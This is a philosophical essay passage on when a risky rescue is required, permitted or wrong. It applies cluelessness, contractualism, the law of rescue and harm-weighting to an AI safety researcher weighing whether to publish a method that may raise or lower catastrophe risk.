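Someone with a circular ranking may accept a pointless loss. If she holds X and expects to end up trading it for Y, she may first agree to swap X for a slightly worse version of X, since she prefers even that to Y. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding any plan that is worse in ordinary expected value on every probability, then bracketing only among the rest. They suspect that this version may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when it should. That would be a serious gap for the researcher, since gathering information may be the only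 thing she is required to do.

### Bracketing and people alive now

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits, because we are usually more clueless about the distant future. An AI catastrophe in the next decade or two would mostly kill people who are alive today, though people often treat AI risk as a distant-future issue. Those deaths would still count if we set aside effects on future generations.

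Even so, bracketing can leave the risk to living people out of the decision. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and the researcher's range is 40–70%. Publishing could raise each living person's chance of dying in it by up to 0.2 percentage points or lower it by up to 0.4. She could instead spend the same few days raising money for bed nets that would save one child. The nets are clearly better for that child, but it is unclear which option is better for anyone else. The bottom-up method sets everyone else aside and chooses the nets. The top-down method also chooses them. It can add at most about 225 other people to the child's group before the possible gain from publishing matches the child's gain, and every group up to that size that includes the child favours the nets.

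If her range were 52–70%, publishing would lower every living person's risk by at least 0.04 percentage points, saving at least 3.2 million lives in expectation. Both methods would then favor publishing, even if she had no idea how it would affect the distant future. So whether bracketing sets AI risk aside depends on whether she can tell if the work helps or harms people over the next few decades, not on how far away the danger is.

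It may seem wrong for one child's life to decide a matter that affects eight billion people. DiGiovanni himself sees little moral urgency in a verdict that leaves out effects we still care about. Impartial Partially replies that we accept the same thing under ordinary uncertainty. If an enormous benefit and an equally large harm each have a probability of exactly one half, they cancel out, and the small, certain effect decides what we should do. The reply is fair, but in that case we know that the large effects balance, whereas the researcher doesn't know whether the large effects of her work do. This gives her a much stronger reason to keep investigating.

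Bracketing may also guide us less than the charity example suggests. In *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), a judge notes that bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If so, we can't set the far future aside, and it is again unclear whether bracketing favors the nets.

### Precise but fragile estimates

The simplest reply is that the researcher should choose a number anyway. DiGiovanni quotes Gregory Lewis, who argues that people like us make better decisions by trying to maximise expected value with precise figures. A precise estimate can also be fragile. She can say 60% and add that a week's investigation might move it to 45% or 75%. She can then act on the 60% if she has to decide today, and use its fragility to judge how much the investigation is worth.

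Lewis also points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and he thinks similar guesses about which actions are best will also be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked a guess about an action's total consequences, so success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence for such guesses. He also thinks claims about "better decisions" are circular, because they score decisions by a precise expected value.

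Lewis's reply is stronger for some of the researcher's questions than for others. She can forecast whether two large companies will adopt her method within a year and later find out whether she was right, but nobody can check an estimate of how much risk a lost month adds. She could use precise figures for the first kind of question and a range for the second. If the overall risk rises throughout that range, or falls throughout it, she doesn't need to settle the dispute.

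Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and that most people just use their judgement. This suggests either that altruists worry too much about cluelessness or that something else causes their discomfort.

### Rules that permit too much

The maximality rule can permit almost anything when the stakes are high. Even if publishing also saved 1,000 lives for certain, the rule would still permit the researcher to withhold, because at 40% publishing adds 16 million expected deaths. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that many of effective altruists' priorities are hard to justify under this rule. He concludes that no compelling decision theory both supports a focus on the long-term future and takes our uncertainty seriously enough. In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*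 (Tremlett, 2026), one of the judges said that any plausible moral view must tell us to save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. The difficulty is to explain why, when the long-term effects of the rescue are also uncertain.

The competition, held in August 2026 on an online forum for effective altruists, drew 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, had all written about cluelessness. They said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000.

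Magnus Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), objects that the maximality rule has too sharp a cutoff. It requires the researcher to publish if the bottom of her range is 51% and makes publishing optional if it is 49%, though nobody can draw the edge of a range that exactly. Vinding wants the case for an action to come in degrees. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The midpoint for publishing is a 0.1-point fall in risk and the half-width is 0.3 points, while both are zero for withholding. The score is therefore one third in favour of publishing, where 1 would mean that the ranges no longer overlap.

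Vinding's formula fits the common-sense view that weak evidence should count for something. But it depends on knowing both ends of the range, which DiGiovanni thinks are hopelessly vague for total consequences. If the researcher's range ran from 25% to 70%, the midpoint would be a small rise in risk and the score would favour withholding. Adding the same background effects to both options can also reverse their ranking, which Clifton considers a serious fault. Vinding replies that the formula is only one example of a graded rule, and that the maximality rule has worse faults.

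Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that even someone who accepts imprecise probabilities can rule out some actions that the maximality rule permits but that are not the best option on any probability in the range. Suppose that if the researcher showed her method to only a few companies, the risk would rise by 0.1 points if the chance of helping is 40% and fall by 0.1 points if it is 70%. This option beats publishing at 40% and withholding at 70%, so the maximality rule permits it. But if she rolled a die and published the method in full only on a five or a six, the expected change in risk would be a rise of 0.07 points at 40% and a fall of 0.13 at 70%. Rolling the die is better on every probability in the range, so she has good reason to reject showing the method to only a few companies.

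Thornley would then have her choose an action that is the single best option on at least one probability. Publishing and withholding both qualify. Clifton called the argument neat but thought that being best on one probability gives an action very little support, since the same action may look terrible on others. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one estimate and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He was reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views, and he questioned whether people who use imprecise probabilities must prefer a die roll. If they need not, the half measure remains permissible too.

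## When a rescue attempt that may do harm is required, permitted or wrong

Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of two other drugs will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. Frank Jackson published this case in 1991, though Donald Regan had already described one with the same structure, as Smith notes in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011).

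Jill should obviously give John the safe drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* scores a complete cure at 100, a partial cure at 90 and death at −100. The safe drug is certain to cure him partially, so its expected value is 90. Each of the others is equally likely to cure him completely or kill him, so its expected value is 0.

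The encyclopedia explains this by separating two senses of "ought". Relative to the facts, Jill ought to give John whichever drug will cure him, but relative to her evidence, she ought to give him the safe one. The second sense guides her choice, and we judge her by it, since we would blame her for risking John's life even if he recovered. Similarly, if the researcher publishes her training method and it raises the risk of catastrophe to 11%, that does not prove she was wrong to publish. A good result also would not excuse her if she had never considered how the method might backfire.

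### Better than nothing is not enough

Whether Jill may gamble also depends on what else she can do. Smith discusses a version by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in which a complete cure is worth 50, death −100 and no treatment 0. Each dangerous drug has an expected value of −25, so if Jill had no safe drug, she should leave John's skin untreated. But if John were about to die of his illness, the same drug, with its even chance of curing him, would be much better than nothing.

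Publishing the method lowers the risk of catastrophe by an expected 0.2 percentage points compared with withholding it. Suppose the researcher could instead publish only the part that detects when a model is ignoring instructions, which would lower the risk by 0.3 points without helping anyone build a better product. Publishing the whole method would then be wrong, although still better than withholding it.

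Smith uses the case of another doctor, Harry, to question whether people should always do what has the highest expected value on their evidence. Harry's patient has a tremor. He can leave it alone or try one of two treatments, and he has no idea how likely the results of each are. But a reliable colleague has told him that leaving it alone does not have the highest expected value. At worst, the patient would lose the use of a foot if untreated, while with either treatment she could lose the use of a hand, a worse loss. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would leave the tremor alone. She concludes only that Zimmerman's argument cannot establish one standard as the whole of moral obligation, not that we should always avoid the worst possible loss. Harry's solution is little help to the researcher, because her worst outcome is possible whether or not she publishes.

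### What the law asks of rescuers

In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Canada, the law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. In a Massachusetts case from 1928, a man who rented out a canoe to a drunk customer was not liable for refusing to help when it capsized. Linden (1971), in *Rescuers and Good Samaritans*, gives several reasons for the rule. Early judges were busy preventing people from attacking one another, and they disliked forcing anyone to be unselfish. It is also hard to say which person on a crowded beach should have saved a drowning man. The rule has exceptions, such as when someone's own carelessness put the victim in danger.

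Vermont went further. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* (1982) describes its law, then the only one in the United States that penalized knowingly failing to help. A person who knows that someone faces grave physical harm must give reasonable assistance, unless others are already doing so. The fine is at most $100. The duty applies only as far as the helper can act without danger to himself and without interfering with "important duties owed to others". That last condition gives some weight to people other than the rescuer and the victim, which many philosophical statements of the duty to rescue do not.

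People have greater legal duties once they begin to help. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, covers anyone who undertakes to protect another person, whether or not for pay. Under the rule, as set out in the Kansas case *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, a rescuer is liable for physical harm that results from a lack of reasonable care if the carelessness increased the risk, or if the victim was harmed because of relying on the help. Section 324A, quoted by the Kansas Court of Appeals in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, makes rescuers similarly liable for harm to third parties. A rescuer who takes reasonable care and still makes things worse is not liable under either section.

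Linden describes a New York case in which a department store took a sick woman into its infirmary and left her there for six hours without medical care. The store had no duty to take her in, but by doing so it prevented anyone else from calling an ambulance.

In *Horsley v. MacLaren*, another of his cases, a passenger called Matthews fell from MacLaren's boat into Lake Ontario, where the water was about 7°C. MacLaren reversed towards him, which was the wrong procedure, drifted away and reversed again. A second passenger, Horsley, dived in to help and died from the shock of the cold. A third jumped in too, and her husband took the controls, approached her bow first and pulled her out. Matthews was lost. The Ontario Court of Appeal excused MacLaren, reasoning that a volunteer is liable only if he leaves the victim worse off.

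Linden agreed that the law should not frighten rescuers away, but he thought this rule might excuse a terribly careless attempt to save someone who was already doomed. He preferred the Good Samaritan laws that more than thirty American jurisdictions had by then passed. These typically excuse ordinary mistakes in an emergency but not gross negligence, so they protect well-meaning people without encouraging incompetent interference. He was unsure whether these laws would lead to more rescues. American courts still disagree about whether volunteers are liable when they carelessly fail to improve a situation. Waisman (2024), in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, would generally hold them liable only if they increased the danger. He makes an exception for rescuers who take charge of someone in an emergency and then act in bad faith.

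A court would probably not treat publishing a paper as undertaking to protect anyone, so these rules are only a moral guide for the researcher. They are most useful when other people rely on the help. If a company tells lawmakers that its safety team has the danger under control, and the lawmakers put off regulation as a result, the company is in a similar position to the department store. Its team then owes more care than a researcher who has promised nothing, because other people have stopped looking for help.

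The reason for excusing Good Samaritans also applies poorly to AI safety. Good Samaritan laws protect people who have to act at once with whatever they have. Alberta's version does not cover a doctor working in a hospital with adequate equipment. A researcher who has months to consult colleagues is more like that doctor, so her good intentions excuse less of what she overlooks.

### Justifying the risk to each person

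Even careful rescuers need a reason to expose other people to danger. Under Scanlon's contractualism, the reason must be one that no affected person could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's objections ex ante, by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by what happens to them.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view. The debate often uses the example of a choice between two vaccines. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a limp. The other leaves 999 out of 1,000 children unharmed but fails completely in the rest, so about 1,000 die. A parent choosing for one child might well choose the riskier vaccine. If it is the better choice for each child, the ex ante view says that no child has a good enough objection to it.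 The ex post view says that we should choose the vaccine that saves them all, because we know that some children will die if we choose the other, and a dying child's objection is much stronger than that of a child with a limp.

The ex ante view supports publishing. If the catastrophe is human extinction, publishing lowers each living person's chance of dying in it from 10% to 9.8%. For someone with 40 years left, that adds about 29 days of life in expectation, while publishing takes the researcher perhaps a few days. She can therefore justify the effort to that person without adding up the gains of eight billion people.

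The ex post view is also easier to satisfy here than in the vaccine case. With the riskier vaccine, some children would almost certainly die who would have lived with the other one. In this case, either decision could cause deaths that the other would have prevented, but the chance is lower for publishing (0.4%) than for withholding (0.6%).

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a different test, which discounts a person's objection when the harm is objectively a matter of chance, but not when we merely don't know whether it will happen. If a vaccine kills only children with a certain gene, a vaccinated child who has the gene is certain to die, even if nobody has tested for it. The researcher's 40% chance of doing harm may be mostly ignorance of this kind. If AI companies have already settled how they would respond to her method, publishing will either raise or lower everyone's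 risk by a full point. Everyone then has a strong objection either to publishing or to withholding, and she can't know which.

### People who lose, people not yet born, and consent

Unequal prospects cause more trouble for the ex ante view, mainly when publishing makes some people's prospects worse. People who gain less than others are a smaller problem. Someone with five years to live gains less than four days from publishing but has no reason to prefer that she withhold the method.

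Suppose publishing the method would help a repressive government control its AI more precisely. The 100 million people living under it would face a chance of death 0.3 percentage points higher overall, while everyone else's chance would fall by 0.2 points. In expectation, publishing would save about 15.8 million lives and lose 300,000. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* explains that the ex ante view favours whoever has the strongest individual claim, which here is anyone who stands to lose 0.3 points. The view therefore implies that publishing would be wrong however many people stood to gain 0.2 points, which is hard to accept. The article argues that the view has other implications that contractualists would reject, and recommends the ex post view instead.

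One response is to allow the risk if the people who bear it receive compensation. This may work for ordinary risks, such as those from traffic or factories, but nobody can compensate people who have died. The researcher would do better to look for a way to release the method without increasing the danger to those people.

The contractualist argument for publishing depends almost entirely on people alive now. If extinction prevents future people from ever existing, there is nobody to whom she owes a justification. Publishing will also change which children people conceive, so later generations can't complain that it made their lives worse than they would have been. Views that add up everyone's welfare also count future lives, which makes an enormous difference. In a footnote to *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill assumes that $10 billion of careful philanthropy would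 lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On that assumption, $10,000 would save seven present-day lives in expectation and prevent the loss of five million future ones.

The living have not consented, either. John can refuse Jill's drugs, but the researcher can't ask eight billion people. She can't require everyone to agree, because that would let one person veto any public policy, and withholding the method also leaves people facing a risk they never accepted. But asking for consent would let people apply their own beliefs and attitude to risk. Someone who thinks the method has only a 45% chance of helping would expect publishing to raise their risk by 0.1 points, and the researcher can't answer them by repeating that she chose 60% as her estimate.

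Her justification therefore depends partly on how good her evidence is. If that evidence is consistent with any chance of helping from 40% to 70%, she can't honestly tell anyone that their prospects will improve. She can, however, publish her reasoning and take objections seriously before she acts.

### How the same argument went in foreign aid

Foreign aid donors have dealt with a similar problem for decades, with far more evidence. Yet *Poverty is No Pond* (Wenar 2010) argues that donors need to know how each dollar will affect the long-term well-being of people in other countries, and that hardly any research answers this. After the Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s, food aid came to about a tenth of the country's production, but on average fewer than 23% of the households short of food received any. Much of the remaining aid ended up for sale, which lowered prices and discouraged farmers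 from growing more.

Wenar also examined a project that seemed unlikely to go wrong. The charity evaluator GiveWell had estimated that one group's sales of cheap bed nets saved a life for about $820. GiveWell based the estimate on the budget, the number of nets, the chance that people would use them, and the chance that a net in use would save a life. It left out whether another organisation would have supplied the nets anyway, whether corrupt officials took some of the money, and whether foreign help made citizens expect less of their government.

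He concluded that some aid probably leaves some people worse off even when it helps overall. He took no position on whether aid does more good than harm. He objected that Singer's principle, as Singer applied it, ignored the risk to other people.

*Risky Giving*, a reply to Wenar, argues that we may impose a fairly small risk of harm to achieve a large and very likely benefit. Its example is a parent who drives two children six hours to Disneyland. There is a small chance that they will die in a crash, and one of them is too young to enjoy the trip, but most of us think the parent does nothing wrong. A $50 donation to a deworming charity pays to treat 100 children, and the article's guess is that its chance of causing economic harm is similarly small.

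The comparison is less reassuring for the researcher, whose 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe is hundreds of times greater than the few-in-a-million chance of death from six hours of driving in the United States. *Risky Giving* considers whether some risks are too large to impose even for a proportionately larger benefit. A fixed limit on risk might oddly permit four quarterly donations but forbid one annual donation of the same total. An AI lab could similarly stay under a limit by dividing a dangerous project into small ones.

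MacAskill's main point in his 2019 reply to Temkin was that almost any action might harm someone, including buying goods from poor countries, so we need to know how large and how likely the possible benefits and harms are. The same point applies to Wenar. MacAskill also thinks donors should look at the best programmes they can find instead of the average one. He cites one review of 22 randomised trials of insecticide-treated nets and another of six, along with surveys showing that more than 80% of one charity's nets were still hanging after six months. Even Angus Deaton, the critic Temkin relied on most, thought health aid had done good.

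MacAskill's reply is convincing about bed nets, and the same reasoning applies to AI, where general doubts about safety work shouldn't settle whether a particular project is worth doing. But a defender of the project needs specific evidence, and evidence like the trials that count malaria cases is rarely available for AI safety. For example, nobody can run a trial on how publishing a method affects a race between companies.

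Wenar describes a Kenyan project that replaced school textbooks with flip charts. One analysis found that the charts raised test scores by 20% of a standard deviation, a second found 5%, and a randomised trial found no improvement. He adds that even a perfect evaluation usually covers a project's immediate aims and leaves out its effects on politics and the economy. An AI safety team that reports only how well its method works also leaves out these wider effects.

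In 2024 Wenar published a critique of effective altruism. John Q (2024), in *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people*, objected that the critique's central premise was that development aid is generally counterproductive, a stronger claim than Wenar had made in 2010. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) defended Wenar's point that aid predictably benefits people with careers in aid agencies, while its effect on those who suffer most is unclear. Safety funding also benefits safety researchers and the people who run safety organisations. This doesn't make their work harmful, but it gives funders good reason to ask someone outside the field to assess it.

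### When to act and when to hold back

A risky rescue is required when all of these are true:

- The danger is grave and the rescuer can help at modest cost.
- On every reasonable reading of the evidence, the attempt lowers the danger, by enough to allow for any extra weight that harms one causes deserve.
- No safer option would do as well.
- The people exposed to the risk can expect to benefit from the attempt.

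If the researcher had strong evidence for her 60% estimate and no better way to release the method, publishing would come close to meeting these conditions, though it would still be unclear how much extra weight to give the harm she might cause. It would be much harder to call publishing a duty if it ended her career.

A rescue attempt is permitted but not required when reasonable estimates disagree about whether it helps, or when it would help but asks too much of the rescuer. This applies to the researcher if her evidence is consistent with any estimate from 40% to 70% and she can't get better evidence. She should still take reasonable care, as the law requires of a volunteer. Someone who gives harm much more weight than benefit may think she should withhold the method.

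The attempt is wrong if a safer option is better on every reasonable estimate, as when Jill gambles with John's skin treatment. It is also wrong if the rescuer skips an easy check that could have changed the decision, or discourages better help by promising more than she can deliver. Imposing a serious new risk on people who gain nothing is usually wrong too, though people who reject comparing claims one by one will disagree if enough other lives depend on it.

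### Duties that remain when the rescue is not required

Wenar thinks affluent people avoid their responsibility in two ways. Some deny that aid can do harm, because the facts threaten their image of themselves as good people. Others decide they can never know what aid will do and go back to their own concerns. A person who has good reason not to attempt a risky rescue still has a duty to look for ways to help.

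She should start by investigating. Wenar suggests that a donor could study one promising project in depth, or press aid agencies to publish where their money goes. He asks more of experts, since they are best able to find out what aid does overall. The duty to investigate AI risk is likewise strongest for people who can learn what outsiders can't. An employee of an AI company may be able to find out whether a safety method led the company to release a model sooner, and a funder can require grantees to report such effects.

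The duty also includes acquiring skill. On MacLaren's boat, the person who brought a passenger out alive did so by approaching her correctly, while Horsley died in a courageous rescue attempt. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk but knows little about the field may do more good by spending a year learning how models are trained, or how governments regulate dangerous technology, than by starting an organisation immediately. Someone who already has the skills has less excuse for waiting.

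A safer way to help may be available in the meantime. *Risky Giving* suggests that a donor who is worried about doing harm could fund research into which aid programmes work, and says this would almost surely do no harm. This advice needs adjusting for AI, because safety research can speed up dangerous AI. Studying how companies use existing safety methods is less likely to do that than inventing better ones. The duty to help remains even if every option in AI safety seems too uncertain. MacAskill makes this point about aid, arguing that even if every development programme did more harm than good, people could still do something about other serious problems, so they could not in good conscience spend the money on a larger house.

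## How much extra weight to give the harm one causes

If the catastrophe in the publication case is human extinction, publishing the method would, in expectation, prevent 48 million deaths and cause 32 million. Someone who gives equal weight to deaths she causes and deaths she prevents should publish. But most people think that killing is worse than failing to save, and many would want the benefit to be much larger than the harm before they took the risk. The harm weight is the number by which one multiplies the harm one causes before comparing it with the benefit one provides.

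### Doing harm, allowing harm and doing good

The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that our reasons against doing harm are stronger than our reasons against allowing an equal harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if doing harm were no worse than allowing it, nobody could object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and there should be an outcry at our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and disease.

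Philippa Foot's jeep case is a standard test. A driver is hurrying to a beach to save five people from drowning in the tide. The only path that will get him there in time is narrow and rocky, and a woman walking on it can't get out of his way. Most people think he must not drive over her, even though the five will drown.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that the doctrine does not fully explain this verdict. The doctrine makes killing the walker worse than letting someone drown. But a driver who carries on also saves five people, and the doctrine doesn't compare doing harm with doing good. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) follow Kagan in adding a second principle, the harm-benefit asymmetry, which says that our reasons against harming people are stronger than our reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

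If it is wrong to kill one person to save five, the harm weight must be more than 5. But Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* describes a runaway trolley that will kill ten people unless he diverts it onto a track where it will kill two. He thinks diverting it is permissible, which implies a weight of 5 or less. No single number fits both verdicts, so the weight seems to depend on how the harm comes about. The walker was safe until the jeep came, whereas the trolley already threatened someone. Publishing is more like diverting the trolley, since everyone already faces a 10% risk, which is one reason to give the researcher a lower weight than the jeep driver.

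### The weighted break-even probability

Let w be the harm weight. As before, p is the chance that a project helps, B is the benefit if it does, and H is the harm if it backfires. The expected benefit is still p × B, but the expected harm now counts as w × (1 − p) × H. The project is worth doing when

p > wH / (B + wH).

| Harm weight | Chance of helping needed if harm and benefit are equal | Chance needed if the harm is half the benefit |
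|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 10 | 91% | 83% |

The researcher has a 60% chance of helping, so she shouldn't publish if harm gets a weight above 1.5. If she could halve the possible harm, she could publish at any weight below 3. A project with odds of 51 to 49, close to what Karnofsky expects of AI safety work, is ruled out at any weight above about 1.04. Someone who accepts his odds therefore can't give harm even 5% extra weight and still support the typical project.

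If the researcher's evidence fits any chance of helping from 40% to 70%, a weight above about 2.3 makes publishing worse than withholding across that whole range. Below that weight, publishing is better at some chances in the range and withholding is better at others, so the maximality rule permits both.

She also has to decide which harm to weight. The limit of 1.5 comes from subtracting the good effects from the bad ones within each outcome before applying the weight. By the earlier breakdown, publishing removes an expected 0.95 points of risk by making AI safer and adds 0.75 points by bringing it sooner. If she weights all of the added risk, the limit falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27. Subtracting first seems right when the same people receive both effects. For example, we don't require an operation to do several times as much good as the incision does harm.

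### Whether to multiply a moral weight by a probability

The formula treats a 40% chance of doing harm as 40% of a harm. Lazar defends this way of extending moral constraints to risky choices. He observes that if one set of principles covered helping people under risk and another covered harming them, we wouldn't know which to apply to an act that might do either. He would instead rank every possible outcome by the strength of the moral reasons for and against it, including each person's special reason not to kill. The outcome in which the driver kills the walker then ranks below the one in which the five drown. He would then multiply each outcome's score by its probability and add up the results.

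He also explains why we shouldn't ignore small probabilities. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn could disregard any outcome with less than a 1% chance. She could then disregard bad weather altogether by dividing it into hundreds of exact combinations of wind and temperature, each with a chance below 1%. An AI company could dismiss a serious danger in the same way, by dividing it into enough separate routes.

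In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) objects to multiplying a harm's weight by its likelihood. He imagines a man who could get his wheat to market quickly by driving a truck across farmland where children, too short for him to see, often run about. That would be wrong. But if the truck carries food to a famine, and it is harvest season, when a strict rule keeps the children away, he ought to drive across. Tenenbaum accepts that the likelihood of harm matters in such cases, but denies that this commits us to multiplying. He thinks multiplying makes sense for someone trying to produce as much value as possible, as an investor does, but not for someone who thinks that morality forbids certain kinds of act. On his view, the risk changes what kind of act the man performs.

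This is a good reason not to treat a harm weight as measurable. But the researcher would still need to judge when a careful attempt to help becomes reckless, and the formula lets her check that her judgements about different projects are consistent.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, makes a weaker claim than Lazar. She holds that the reason against an act that may do harm is stronger than the reason for an act equally likely to prevent an equal harm. She doesn't say how much stronger, or that its strength rises in proportion to the probability of harm. Her principle therefore counts against an act that is as likely to cause a harm as to prevent an equal one, but it doesn't settle whether to act when the odds are 60 to 40 in favor of preventing the harm.

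### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that giving any extra weight to the harm one causes leads to absurd conclusions. They start with the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box, with an unknown number of sides. You get $1 for shaking the box. If the total is below average, you also save a life. Otherwise you kill someone. Someone who gives extra weight to the harm they cause should leave the box alone, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the equal chance of taking one.

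A drive to the supermarket, like helping the old lady across the road, changes which children other people conceive. Those children and their descendants will cause some fatal car crashes and prevent others, perhaps thousands of each over time. The driver has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents. But if the deaths one causes count for more than the deaths one prevents, the trip is wrong, because the groceries are far too small a benefit to make up the difference.

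Staying at home also affects who lives and who dies, but a person who sits still seems only to allow those effects. She might worry that she is giving up the chance to do good, but MacAskill and Mogensen reply that doing good ourselves is no better than letting it happen. If you could save one person with the last vial of a drug, or let someone else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved. Sitting still therefore avoids the extra weight on harm, and there is no extra weight on doing good to offset this. It follows that we should do as little as possible, much like devout Jains who end their lives by sitting motionless until they starve. MacAskill and Mogensen find this conclusion absurd and see it as a reason to doubt the usual views about doing harm.

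They consider six objections:

| Objection | MacAskill and Mogensen's reply |
|---|---|
| We can ignore effects that nobody can foresee. | No fixed cut-off works. We might press a button with a tiny chance of killing one person, but not if it had the same chance of killing a million. |
| We don't do harm if it comes about through other people's choices. | An arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator does harm. |
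| The chain of causes is too long and tangled. | Suppose a button on a magician's box starts a machine with millions of parts, which kills someone in the front row. Whoever presses it does harm, even if nobody knows how the machine works. |
| An act is permissible if it makes nobody's prospects worse. | A town may not buy an ambulance that won't brake for pedestrians, as in Frances Kamm's case, even if it improves everyone's chance of survival. |
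| Future people can't be victims, because without our act they would not exist. | For hundreds of years, many of the victims will be people who would have existed anyway. |
| Sitting still can also be a way of doing harm. | It can, as when an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you smother her by not moving, but such cases are unusual. |

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to aim at improving the very long-term future. Suppose that, over the centuries, anything we do causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If deaths caused count twice as much as deaths prevented, that leaves a deficit equal to 1,000 lives. The benefit of buying a carton of milk can't make up for that, but work that prevents millions of expected deaths can. This makes morality very demanding, because only actions that serve the long-term future are permitted. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, and point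 out that consequentialism is just as demanding.

This justifies AI safety work, which aims to prevent extinction, only if the work is good enough in expectation to overcome the weight. Southan explains in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the argument, that the benefits must outweigh the harms by a large margin. At odds of 51 to 49, the benefits are only 1.04 times as large as the harms. Even at the researcher's better odds, a weight of 2 makes the 32 million expected deaths she would cause count as 64 million, more than the 48 million she would prevent. Their way out works for people who know that they are making the future better, and the researcher doesn't know that.

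### Replies that limit the extra weight

Unruh thinks the constraint against doing harm still allows everyday actions like driving to the supermarket. Suppose Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will probably fall on the traffic. She endangers the drivers. Now suppose a rock is already there, and she swaps it for another that is just as likely to fall. The new rock may fall at a different time and hit a different driver, but she hasn't increased anyone's risk. Unruh compares everyday actions to swapping the rock. They change who will be harmed in the distant future, but they don't make harm more likely for any particular person, so the reason against them is much weaker.

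*The Paralysis Argument* rejected a similar defence because of the case of the ambulance that won't brake. Unruh answers that the constraint concerns each kind of harm, not a person's overall prospects. A company whose product raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another by the same amount still does harm. Likewise, the ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, even though it also makes them more likely to reach hospital alive. But a town could buy another ordinary ambulance without raising the risk of being run over if it gave its drivers enough extra training to prevent an increase in ambulance accidents. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) develops her view that if an act increases nobody's risk beforehand, doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it.

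Whether the extra weight applies to the researcher's choice depends on how finely she divides the ways of dying. If all deaths in an AI catastrophe count as one harm, it doesn't apply, because publishing lowers everyone's risk of that harm. If deaths are separated by cause, as with the two cancers, publishing lowers the risk from AI that ignores instructions but raises the risk from AI that arrives before people are ready, and the extra weight applies to the second. Treating them as one harm seems better here, because one catastrophe could easily have both causes. But a worldwide dictatorship that uses obedient AI is a different harm, and the extra weight should apply to any increase in that risk.

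Unruh also argues that we may impose small risks if a ban on doing so would take over our lives, as a ban on cooking or driving would. This argument gives the researcher little help, because a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe is not small and giving up one paper would not take over her life.

Richard Chappell suggests a narrower constraint in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), crediting the idea to David O'Brien. The extra weight would apply only to harm that we intend or use as a means. Drivers don't intend the distant deaths that follow from their trips, so the constraint wouldn't paralyze them. The researcher doesn't intend to speed up AI or gain anything from the danger, so she can use a weight of 1. The constraint would apply to someone who released an unsafe model hoping that a small disaster would frighten governments into acting.

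This version has a drawback, because the jeep driver doesn't intend the walker's death or need it in order to reach the beach. Chappell suspects that we object to running her over mainly because the harm is vivid, whereas unknown future victims don't provoke the same feeling. If vividness is a poor reason to count some harms more than others, we should doubt the large weight that the jeep case seems to support.

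### Harm through other people's choices

The researcher's paper can do damage only if companies respond to it badly. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing should not cover harm that is "remote from what we do" and more directly due to someone else's wrongdoing. The arms dealer's case shows that other people's choices don't fully excuse us, but not that we are as responsible as if we had done the harm ourselves. He also knows that his customer will murder civilians, while the researcher thinks that companies will probably use her method in a way that lowers the risk. If she would give a harm she caused directly a weight of 2, and other people's choices remove half of the extra weight, she is left with 1.5, at which publishing exactly breaks even.

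The dealer also knows that a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale if he refuses. Most of us still think he should refuse, which is a problem for AI companies that argue someone worse would take their place. Unruh cites Fiona Woollard's view that harming someone is much easier to justify if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. So it matters that a rival would do the same thing, but there may still be a good reason not to take part.

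The researcher also can't say that the harm was unforeseeable. Unruh imagines someone pouring an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. That person can't predict who will suffer or when, but still has a strong reason not to do it. The researcher likewise knows that her method could bring dangerous AI sooner, even if she can't predict which company will build it or when.

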